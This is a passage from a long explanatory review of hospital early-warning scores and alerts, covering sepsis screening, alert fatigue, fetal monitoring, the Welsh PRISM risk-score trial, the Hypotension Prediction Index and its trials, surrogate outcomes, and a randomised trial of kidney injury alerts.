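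Doctors could limit the harm by stopping antibiotics early, but they often don't. In the department with standardised screening, patients without a bacterial infection took antibiotics for a median of 7 days, compared with 10 for those with one. *Antibiotic de-escalation in sepsis patients is uncommon, US study finds*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that doctors at 236 hospitals seldom narrowed or stopped broad-spectrum treatment. A four-hospital group near Chicago had a specialist review each new course within 24 hours and advise stopping if infection was unlikely. Patients whose doctors followed the advice had fewer adverse drug events, according to *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events*.

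Faster treatment doesn't have to mean more antibiotics. CIDRAP describes a study of 152 US hospitals where doctors gave the first dose sooner over the period from 2013 to 2018. Michigan Medicine's *Antibiotic use and sepsis make recent improvements* reports that over the same years the share of patients treated fell slightly and the length of treatment fell more.

A patient who triggers a false alarm for sepsis may still be seriously ill with something else. In Shappell and colleagues' study, 9.0% of the patients without a likely bacterial infection died in hospital, compared with 4.9% of those with one. The first group's diagnoses included viral infections, cancers, internal bleeding and pancreatitis, and St Emlyn's suggests that the focus on sepsis may have delayed the right treatment for some of them. An alert labelled "sepsis" could make such delays more likely than one labelled "this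 patient is getting worse".

### Fluids and intensive care

Large volumes of fluid can leak into the lungs, a condition called pulmonary oedema. The ARISE FLUIDS trial (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to more fluid, or to less fluid and earlier use of drugs that raise blood pressure. The high-fluid group received about 1.1 litres more in 24 hours. Pulmonary oedema developed in 5.0% of the high-fluid group and 0.6% of the low-fluid group, or one extra case for every 23 patients given more fluid. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, so they may have looked harder for oedema in the high-fluid group.

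Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Survival was also similar, according to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, which coordinated the trial in New Zealand.

Everyone in that trial had septic shock, so they all could benefit from treatment. If doctors mistake heart failure for sepsis, the patient gains nothing from the fluid and is probably at higher risk of oedema. Such mistakes are not rare. Among patients with normal immune systems whom Gupta and colleagues judged unlikely to have a bacterial infection, about a fifth had symptoms explained by heart disease or an existing excess of fluid. Most oedema is treatable, however. In *Beyond SEP-1 Compliance* (2024), 5 of 121 patients developed it after a large infusion, and none needed mechanical help with breathing.

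The best test of sending more patients to intensive care comes from France. *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality* (Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues, 2017) compared hospitals that systematically referred critically ill patients aged 75 or over with hospitals that kept their usual practice. There were 11 hospitals in the first group and 13 in the second, and the patients had no active cancer and had been functioning well beforehand (American College of Cardiology, *ICU Triage in the Elderly*, 2017). The policy raised intensive care admissions but had no effect on deaths within six months (Chen, *More ICU Care Does Not Equal Better Survival for Elderly Patients*). A transfer on a false alarm has even less chance of helping than a transfer of one of these seriously ill patients, and it occupies a bed that someone else may need.

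### Alert fatigue and workload

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alerts after seeing many that required no action. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at Duke University's hospitals, which built NEWS into their electronic records. The system produced 175,357 alerts among 42,920 patients, or about four each, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change significantly.

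Even a glance adds up at that volume. If each alert took one minute, the total would be about 2,900 hours of nursing time.

The 86% figure doesn't prove that the nurses were fatigued, because many of the alerts were for stable patients and ignoring those may have been right from the first day. If the response rate fell over time while the alerts stayed equally accurate, that would be better evidence of fatigue. The more serious danger is that a nurse who is used to dismissing alerts will dismiss a correct one.

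High alert volume is at least partly a choice. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all of these alerts and usually accepted them. The two systems differ in more than volume, so comparing them can't show how many alerts a nurse will tolerate.

Response rates also leave out the patients who never trigger an alert. On the invented ward, the alert on the top group produces 76 false alarms, which would take 19 hours of staff time at 15 minutes each. If the staff have no spare time, some of that time comes out of the care of the 900 patients without an alert, who include 26 of the 50 patients who will deteriorate.

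### False reassurance

A low score can do harm if staff treat it as proof that a patient is safe. In the Rome emergency department described in the first section, 44% of the patients who died or went to intensive care within 24 hours (about 1,900 people) had a NEWS2 score of 4 or less on arrival.

Some hospital rules let staff treat a low NEWS2 as reassuring. As the first section described, they allow longer gaps between observations and, in suspected sepsis, a longer wait for antibiotics. These rules save much unnecessary work and are reasonable for most patients. But unless the nurse overrides them, they also change the care of a patient whose score is misleadingly low, even if the nurse is uneasy.

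Suppose nurses on the invented ward would have spotted 10 of the 26 unflagged patients on their own, but the low scores now lead them to overlook 4 of those 10. These 4 miss a treatment that prevents a quarter of deteriorations, so one more patient deteriorates. After allowing for the side effects the 4 avoid, the alert's net gain falls from 3.5 patients to about 2.6.

A validation study would not detect this loss, because sensitivity reflects how many patients a score misses, but not how many of them staff would have found without it. To measure that, researchers have to compare the care of low-scoring patients with and without the system in use.

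### Fetal monitoring during labour

Maternity wards have used continuous electronic fetal monitoring for decades, and it produces many false alarms. It records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labour. Some heart rate patterns can mean that the baby is short of oxygen, and doctors may respond with a caesarean. Instead of continuous monitoring, a midwife can listen to the heartbeat at regular intervals.

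The Cochrane review *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM) for fetal assessment during labour* (Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues, 2017) combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Continuous monitoring raised the caesarean rate by 63% and halved the rate of newborn seizures. It made no clear difference to deaths or cerebral palsy among the babies, the outcomes doctors most wanted to prevent.

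Among 1,000 women with a caesarean rate of 10% and a newborn seizure rate of 3 in 1,000 (both round numbers for illustration), continuous monitoring would lead to 63 more caesareans and prevent one or two seizures. Preventing a seizure is a benefit, but a caesarean is major surgery and can complicate later pregnancies.

Electronic fetal monitoring produces many false alarms, partly because abnormal traces are common and brain injury is rare. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (Nelson, Dambrosia and colleagues, 1996) found that only 0.19% of normal-weight babies with the abnormal patterns studied had cerebral palsy, a positive predictive value of about 1 in 500.

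Staff may also have been misreading the traces, so *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (INFANT Collaborative Group, 2017) tested whether software would help. The trial included about 47,000 women in the UK and Ireland, all with continuous monitoring. For half of them, software also analysed the trace and alerted staff to abnormalities. The share of babies with a poor outcome, such as death or signs of brain injury, was 0.7% in both groups. Development was also similar among the children followed to age two.

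INFANT compared monitoring with and without the software, so it doesn't show whether monitoring itself is worthwhile. But it was a large test of the idea behind many hospital alerts, that a computer will detect problems busy staff miss, and detecting more problems did not help the babies.

### Risk scores in Welsh general practice

The PRISMATIC trial, reported by Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested a risk score called PRISM in 32 general practices in south Wales. PRISM estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next year. It was meant to keep people out of hospital, and doctors could offer the patients at highest risk home visits, reviews or better-coordinated care.

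The practices received PRISM in a random order over about a year, so the researchers could compare periods with and without it while allowing for trends over time. The trial covered 230,099 patients. PRISM ranked them by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75, but underestimated the risk of the patients it ranked highest.

Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Health care costs rose by £76 per patient per year, although the software and training cost only 11 pence per patient in the first year. Deaths did not differ. Surveyed patients reported better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction with their care.

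Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have been good for the patients. A plan to give practices more access to community care teams also did not go ahead, so doctors had a list of high-risk patients but few new services to offer them.

The size of the increase depends on the method of analysis. The percentages come from a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to a patient's first admission than to a sixth. In plain numbers, the adjusted increase was about 5 emergency admissions per 1,000 people a year. It came mainly from the second-lowest of four risk groups:

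| Risk group | Share of patients | Change in emergency admissions per 1,000 people a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 80% | +2 |
| Second | 15% | +53 |
| Third | 4.5% | −35 |
| Highest | 0.5% | −63 |

On the logarithmic scale, admissions rose in all four groups, and most steeply in the highest-risk group. The two methods therefore give different results for the patients the tool was meant to help. Total days in hospital also rose on one scale and fell slightly on the other. The trial is good evidence that PRISM did not produce the large savings its supporters hoped for, but weaker evidence that it increased admissions among high-risk patients.

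The result is also hard to interpret because the trial tested the score together with paid reviews, and nobody can separate their effects. The Welsh government was paying practices to list the 5% of patients at highest risk, review a tenth of them and hold at least four meetings a year about their care, according to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*. Practices in the trial received the money throughout but didn't have to do the reviews until they had PRISM. They logged in to PRISM only about eight times each on average, mostly to print lists for the payment scheme.

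### When a false alarm is cheap

Supporters of early warning systems can argue that treatment causes most of these harms, not the alerts themselves. If an alert prompts only a quick review, a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time. Some hospitals therefore use a tiered response, in which a nurse checks the patient first and calls a doctor only if something seems wrong.

The ward shows when this works. The first row below treats everyone in the top group, and the other two add a nurse's review before treatment:

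| Response to the 100 alerts | Treated: will deteriorate | Treated: will not | Deteriorations averted minus serious harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone flagged | 24 | 76 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Accurate review | 20 | 19 | 5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |
| Less accurate review | 16 | 19 | 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 |

Both reviews spare 57 patients an unnecessary treatment. But with the less accurate review, 8 patients who will deteriorate also go untreated, so the ward would do better to treat everyone flagged than to use that review.

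*Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* (Furukawa, Dieringer and colleagues, 2021) reports on sepsis screening at two Los Angeles hospitals. After a positive screen, nurses told a doctor, took blood cultures and measured lactate, but only the doctor could order antibiotics. Of 576 positive screens, 131 (23%) led to new or stronger antibiotics within three hours, and 76 (13%) led to a diagnosis of a new infection. Patients stayed on the antibiotics for more than three days without an apparent infection in only 17 cases (3%).

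That is a low rate of over-treatment, though the true figure may be higher. Of the 76 new infections, 38 were pneumonia, and only 19 of those met the full diagnostic criteria. If the other 19 diagnoses were wrong, the rate would be about 6%. The screen could also be positive only if a nurse suspected infection, which filtered out some of the false alarms that an automatic score would produce. About 70% of the patients were already on antibiotics before the screen, so fewer could be started on them unnecessarily. Furukawa and colleagues cite a similar screen elsewhere, after which doctors started or strengthened antibiotics in 56% of cases.

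A first check can also protect doctors' time. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital programme in which one in five alerts led to a medical evaluation, and doctors diagnosed sepsis in about one in four of the patients they evaluated. Without the first check, they would have seen about 20 patients per diagnosis. The published ratios don't show how many of the patients who weren't evaluated by a doctor had sepsis.

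Tiers can also be built into the score itself. Joshi and colleagues gave their Wigan model an amber alert and a more selective red one. By their criteria, 60% of red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2. They tested the model on past records, so they don't yet know whether staff would respond better to it.

A tiered response keeps the burden of false alarms low only if the first check is quick, the alerts are few enough for staff to answer, and the person who responds is free to do nothing. That last condition may be the hardest to meet. In *Clinicians’ decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth*, 24 UK clinicians described feeling compelled to start antibiotics because they feared missing a case. If every reviewer feels that way, the review filters out nobody, and every false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment.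 Even an alert that leaves every decision to the doctor may cause harm, as a trial of kidney alerts in a later section suggests.

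## Does a high risk mean that early treatment will help?

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate. The treatment effect is a separate quantity, the difference between a patient's risk with the treatment and without it. Two patients with the same risk can have very different treatment effects.

In the invented ward example so far, treating the top group averts 6 of its 24 deteriorations and seriously harms 2.5 patients. If these patients didn't respond to the treatment, treating them would avert no deteriorations and still seriously harm 2.5 patients, although the score would remain perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.76.

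Early treatment could easily fail to help high-risk patients. Some are dying of a disease that the treatment doesn't affect, and others are so ill by the time they reach the highest-risk group that treatment comes too late. In the French trial described in the previous section, hospitals sent more critically ill older patients to intensive care, but just as many died.

### When benefit rises with risk

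If a treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, a patient's benefit is their untreated risk multiplied by that proportion, so the patients with the highest scores gain the most. The threshold formula assumes that the proportion is constant, which is reasonable when the treatment acts on a cause of most of the events.

The table compares the ward's usual treatment, which prevents a quarter of events, with one that works only early in an illness. The second treatment prevents half of the events in the two lower-risk groups and none in the highest-risk group.

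| Risk without treatment | Patients | Serious harms if all are treated | Averted: a quarter in every group | Averted: early-only treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6% | 200 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 24% | 100 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 |

The ward should give the treatment that works only early to the middle group and nobody else. An alert on the top group would select patients who should not get it, and a validation study could not reveal this mistake either.

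Harm can rise with risk too, since frail patients often tolerate drugs badly, and the extra harm can cancel the extra benefit.

A randomised trial that reports its results separately for patients at low and high risk is the most direct way to find out which pattern holds. Such a trial needs many more patients than one that measures only the average effect.

### Why treated patients look safer than they are

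In the 1990s, a US research project built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average.

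The project's most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could not inspect the network for the asthma pattern or others like it. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that shows the contribution of each input as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, but doctors could see it in the graph and remove it.

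Removing asthma from the model doesn't correct the predicted risk, though. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, that 20% of those with asthma would die with ordinary care, and that intensive care prevents three-quarters of those deaths. The records then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma. Removing asthma from the model raises their predicted risk to about 10%, which is still half their risk with ordinary care.

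The 5% prediction is correct, and it would be well calibrated in a validation study at hospitals with the same treatment habits. It does harm only when somebody uses it to decide which patients can go without the treatment that lowered their risk to 5%.

Most hospital records contain milder versions of this problem. If staff already gave the ward's treatment to everyone in the top group, the 24% in the records would be the risk with treatment, and the risk without it would be 32%. The more effective the existing care, the more a model trained on the records understates the untreated risk. (A score that changes care also changes the records that later models learn from, which a later section covers.)

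### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A model meant to guide treatment should state which treatment its predictions assume. Researchers can estimate two risks for a patient with characteristics x and subtract one from the other:

treatment effect(x) = risk(x) without treatment − risk(x) with treatment

No one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so studies have to compare different patients. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, which makes the groups comparable. In ordinary records, staff chose whom to treat, usually for good reasons, so the treated and untreated groups may not be comparable.

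Suppose that half of the ward's top group look worse than the other half. Their risk without treatment is 40%, compared with 8% for the rest, which averages 24%. Staff treat 40 of the 50 who look worse and 10 of the 50 who look better, and the treatment prevents a quarter of events in both:

| | Treated: deteriorate | Untreated: deteriorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look worse | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
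| Look better | 0.6 of 10 (6%) | 3.2 of 40 (8%) |
| **All** | **12.6 of 50 (25%)** | **7.2 of 50 (14%)** |

The treatment looks dangerous in the bottom row, but the two rows above it show the true benefit. A model that includes how ill the patients looked can average over the two halves to give the correct risks of 24% if staff treat nobody and 18% if they treat everybody.

Adjustment works only if the record contains whatever influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If the nurses' impression was never recorded, adjusting for the other variables won't account for it. The method also needs both treated and untreated patients of every kind. If staff had treated all 50 patients who looked worse, these data couldn't show what happens to such patients without treatment. The pneumonia records had much the same gap for patients with asthma. Finally, the treatment has to be the same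 wherever the estimate is used. An estimate based on antibiotics given within an hour doesn't apply to a hospital that takes four hours to give them.

A model can recommend treatments without estimating their effects. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to predict which of ten treatments a patient with a high eCART score needs. Reviewers read the records of 2,480 patients who had truly deteriorated and marked the treatments they judged lifesaving, such as antibiotics or a blood transfusion. On 622 patients from a health system not used for training, the average AUC ranged from 0.66 for anticoagulants to 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart rhythm.

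The reviewers could mark a treatment that the patient never received, so the models do more than copy existing practice. But the reviewers did not compare outcomes with and without the treatment. A high prediction for antibiotics means that a reviewer would probably call them lifesaving for this patient, and doesn't measure how much they would lower the risk of death.

Pulick and colleagues also left out about 1,500 patients, mostly because the high score was a false alarm. A recommendation attached to every alert would reach such patients too. Earlier treatment had the most room to help patients who needed drugs to support the circulation, because only 12% of them had received the drugs before the high score. But the models were weak at predicting that need, with an average AUC of 0.67.

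### The Hypotension Prediction Index

One risk score, the Hypotension Prediction Index, has gone from validation to large trials of the treatment it triggers. The index, sold by the US company Edwards Lifesciences, warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. It defines hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients whose pressure falls this low during surgery are more likely to have kidney injury or heart damage, or to die, afterwards.

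The Hypotension Prediction Index predicts hypotension from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) describes how the index's developers screened 3,022 features of the wave and some 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. A logistic regression converts these into a number from 0 to 100, and the alarm is usually set to sound at 85. The developers reported an AUC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead.

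Enevoldsen and Vistisen thought the published curve looked highly improbable. At one threshold, the index appeared to catch more than 60% of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms, even though sudden bleeding or a surgeon's movement can change a patient's blood pressure at any moment during an operation.

They traced the result to how the developers had selected their data. For each hypotensive event, the developers took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For comparison, they took readings from the middle of 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 throughout. A dip to 70 that then recovered could not appear in the comparison group, so every reading below 75 in the data was followed by hypotension.

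In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 readings come before hypotension. An alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is below 75 catches 70 of them, but it also sounds for 270 of the other 900. Its specificity is therefore 70%, and about one alarm in five is correct. The developers' rule would delete those 270 readings, which would raise specificity and positive predictive value to 100% without any change to the alarm.

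Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a simulation of this kind. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial by Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), reports that selection alone raised the AUC of current blood pressure from 0.75 to 0.93. It rightly cautions that the simulation can't prove the index's own accuracy was inflated, because it used blood pressure rather than the index, whose formula is secret. But another team had seen the same effect in real patients. When they predicted hypotension by extending the recent trend in blood pressure, a similar restriction raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.88.

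### The developers' reply

Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the index, still advertises it as a better predictor than mean arterial pressure and other routine measurements. Its undated brochure, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, cites a two-centre study in which the index outperformed them. Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of only one study that had compared the index with current pressure. It reported AUCs of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for pressure, but its methods section did not explain how the data were selected well enough for them to interpret the difference.

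The fullest reply is Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Five of its 14 authors work for Edwards, and most of the others have received fees from the company. They reanalysed more than 4 million readings from 2,022 patients, first using the original selection and then including nearly every reading outside a hypotensive event. For predictions five minutes ahead from an arterial catheter, the index's AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.923.

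The drop is small, which supports the claim that the index predicts hypotension well. But the same analysis gave an AUC of 0.932 for current blood pressure alone, so the 23 features did no better than a measurement already shown on the monitor.

Davies and colleagues offer several reasons to prefer the index anyway. At a pressure of 75 it can take any value from 7 to 98, so it is not just blood pressure on another scale. The index does contain extra information, but that is useful only if it improves the predictions, and the AUCs show no such gain. They also point out that any measurement predicts its own near future. Heart rate predicts a low heart rate, and pressure has to pass through 70 on its way to 65. This explains why blood pressure predicts so well, but it doesn't make the index a better predictor.

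Their strongest argument is about over-treatment. The best cut-off for blood pressure would be about 72, but only 18% of readings at 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. An anaesthetist who acted on every such reading would mostly treat patients who didn't need it.

The index has the same weakness. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms in 91 patients who had 448 episodes of hypotension. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until the hypotension began.

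| Alarm | Average warning | Correct alarms | Episodes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, immediate | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75, immediate | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The first alarm is clearly the most precise, but the differences largely disappeared when Rellum and colleagues made the blood pressure alarms wait 40 seconds as well. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the delay, which could be added to any monitor. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients, also found little difference when the alarms were immediate. In that study, 31.9% of alarms were correct for the index and 32.9% for a pressure of 72.

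Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* that the selection may have caused the algorithm to learn almost entirely from blood pressure. A study cited in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* found a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and blood pressure. On the published evidence, both the index and a blood pressure reading predict hypotension well.

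### Less low blood pressure

An index that provides no information beyond blood pressure could still help patients if it made anaesthetists act sooner. Four small trials had tested this by 2022. In three of them, with 267 patients in total, patients had less hypotension when anaesthetists followed the index. In the fourth, with 214 patients, the amount of hypotension was about the same with or without the index. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* suggests this may be because anaesthetists often did not act on the index's alerts, which gave little warning or came with complicated treatment instructions.

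These trials usually report a time-weighted average, which combines how far the pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there. A patient who spends 20 minutes at 60 mmHg during a 200-minute operation scores 5 × 20 / 200 = 0.5 mmHg. In the trial by Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, the median was 0.50 mmHg with standard care and 0.16 mmHg with the index, which is like cutting the 20 minutes in the example to about 6. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels.

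Such a result doesn't show that the predictions were responsible. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that closer attention to blood pressure might explain it, and that a simple alarm at 75 might work as well. Such an alarm may not help, however. In a trial of 1,598 patients cited by Wijeysundera and colleagues, extra alarms for low blood pressure had no effect on hypotension, perhaps because they sounded only after it had begun.

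### Kidney injury in 28 hospitals

The largest trial of the index tested whether using it made patients better off. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned patients to two groups at 28 hospitals experienced with the index, 27 in Spain and one in Jordan. In one group, anaesthetists gave fluid or drugs according to a set protocol when the index exceeded 80. In the other, they followed their usual practice. The analysis included 917 patients.

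| Outcome | Index group (459) | Standard care (458) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 28 (6.1%) | 32 (7.0%) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Drugs to support blood pressure during surgery | 89.1% | 76.9% |

The index therefore led to drug treatment for about one extra patient in eight, with no clear benefit.

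The trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.49. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic, and kidney injury was rarer than they expected. If using the index prevented a quarter of cases, like the treatment on the ward, the rate would fall from 7.0% to about 5.3%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 6,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

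A bigger problem is that Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not measure how much hypotension the patients had, or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. They reasoned that earlier studies had already shown a reduction in hypotension. So nobody can tell whether the index failed to prevent hypotension in these hospitals or prevented it without helping the kidneys. Usual practice was also good, since 46% of the standard group had advanced monitoring of blood flow from the heart.

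Among patients without chronic high blood pressure, the risk of kidney injury was about two-thirds lower with the index. The treatment effect may really differ between groups, but the researchers tested several subgroups, and the difference was no longer significant once they corrected for that.

Members of the same group then pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025). Patients in the index-guided groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure. The odds ratio was 0.85 for kidney injury (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13) and 1.10 for complications (0.83 to 1.46). There were too few deaths to draw conclusions about mortality.

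The hypotension and kidney results come largely from different patients. The seven trials that measured hypotension had 617 patients in total, while 917 of the 1,310 patients in the kidney analysis came from the 28-hospital trial, which didn't measure hypotension. According to the meta-analysis, the hypotension results are also at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients were in the index group.

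### Trials of higher blood pressure targets

If low blood pressure itself harms patients, keeping it higher by any method should help. Several recent trials have tested this without the index.

IMPROVE-multi (2025), summarised on the website Critical Care Reviews, enrolled high-risk patients having major abdominal surgery at 15 German university hospitals. Anaesthetists kept one group's blood pressure at or above each patient's own night-time average, typically about 84 mmHg, and aimed for at least 65 mmHg in the other group. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.0 mmHg with the personal target and 0.5 mmHg with the routine one, the same as in Tsoumpa and colleagues' control group. Anaesthetists using the personal target therefore removed nearly all of the low pressure, which is more than the index achieved.

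Even so, 33.5% of the patients with personal targets died or had kidney injury, heart muscle injury or cardiac arrest within a week, compared with 30.5% of the others. The confidence interval for the risk ratio was 0.93 to 1.30, so any benefit is probably small. More patients in the personal-target group already had chronic high blood pressure, which may have slightly worsened that group's results.

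The PRETREAT trial used a risk score to guide early treatment. *The effect of proactive versus reactive treatment of hypotension on postoperative disability* (Kant, van Klei and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan to compare treating hypotension before it happens with treating it afterwards. According to Critical Care Reviews, patients in the early-treatment group had less hypotension but no less disability six months later, and the researchers stopped the trial because a benefit had become unlikely.

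By contrast, patients in an earlier trial called INPRESS had less organ damage when doctors tailored blood pressure to each person's normal level. But the two groups also received different drugs, so the blood pressure target may not be the reason.

The pooled evidence now supports the trials that found no benefit. ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets Do Not Improve Outcomes* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 15 trials with 15,603 adults. With higher targets, the risk ratio was 0.95 for kidney injury (0.85 to 1.06) and 1.02 for heart muscle injury (0.94 to 1.12). Unlike the trials of the index, these trials together included enough patients to make a one-quarter reduction in kidney injury very unlikely. Confusion after surgery was less common with higher targets, but the evidence is not yet firm.

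### Blood pressure as a surrogate outcome

Blood pressure during surgery is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of something patients care about, such as kidney function or survival. The evidence for using it came from observational studies, in which patients with longer and deeper hypotension had more kidney injury.

That association has at least two explanations. Low pressure may leave the kidneys with too little blood. Alternatively, patients with weak hearts, severe inflammation or more difficult operations may be prone to both low pressure and kidney injury, and correcting the pressure would then treat a sign of the problem. Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the 28-hospital trial, consider the second explanation plausible. They cite an experiment in which lowering the blood pressure increased the oxygen in the deeper part of the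 kidney, probably because the kidney was filtering less blood and so using less oxygen.

A surrogate can also mislead when it does cause the outcome, because the treatment may affect the outcome in other ways. Drugs that narrow blood vessels raise blood pressure, but they can also change blood flow within the kidney. Passos and colleagues note that in some studies patients who receive higher doses have more kidney injury, though sicker patients also need higher doses. If earlier treatment prevents some injuries by raising blood pressure but the drugs cause others, blood pressure records will show only the benefit.

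A surrogate can stand in for an outcome only if trials show that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome by a predictable amount. A correlation among patients is not enough. Blood pressure during surgery does not currently meet this standard, at least for the range of pressures in these trials. None of the trials left one group with severe, prolonged hypotension, so their results are not a reason to tolerate it.

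Researchers will keep using surrogates because they save so much time. Tsoumpa and colleagues needed 99 patients to show a difference in blood pressure, compared with the about 6,000 needed to show a one-quarter reduction in kidney injury. A small trial like this is a sensible first step, because an alert that doesn't change blood pressure is unlikely to protect the kidneys by that route, and a hospital can drop it early.

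The usual measure of deterioration has a milder form of the same weakness, because it includes unplanned transfers to intensive care, which partly depend on staff decisions. If transfers fall after a hospital introduces an early warning system, patients may be healthier, or equally ill patients may be staying on the ward. A rise may mean that staff are rescuing people sooner. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from a single outcome that combines transfers and deaths, so trials need to report deaths separately.

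## What have randomised trials of hospital alerts found?

Four large randomised trials have tested alerts for hospital patients, covering about 143,000 patients and hospital stays in total. Three reported fewer deaths, but two of those results depend heavily on how the researchers adjusted or counted the deaths. The fourth found no benefit overall and more deaths at two small hospitals. On the reported results, alerts appear to have a better record than the blood pressure index, the fetal heart software and the Welsh admission score, none of which reduced deaths or serious harm in its largest trial.

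Some of these alerts detect a condition that the patient already has, such as a loss of kidney function visible in today's blood test. They can help only if staff would otherwise have missed the condition or acted on it late. Others predict an event that hasn't happened yet, which is useful only if staff can do something to prevent it.

### Kidney injury alerts at six hospitals

Acute kidney injury causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it. Many hospitals in the US and Britain therefore introduced automatic alerts, assuming that doctors who knew about the injury would treat it better. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

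This was a detection alert. When software found a recent rise in creatinine, the patient was randomly assigned to a visible or silent alert. A visible alert appeared as a pop-up whenever a doctor, or anyone else who could write orders, opened the patient's record. It stopped appearing for 48 hours once that person had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. The pop-up linked to a list of low-risk tests but gave no advice on treatment.

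| Outcome within 14 days | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The main outcome, in the first row, had a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the trial rules out the 20% reduction the researchers had hoped for. Doctors changed their treatment only slightly in response to the alerts. For example, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% of those without one.

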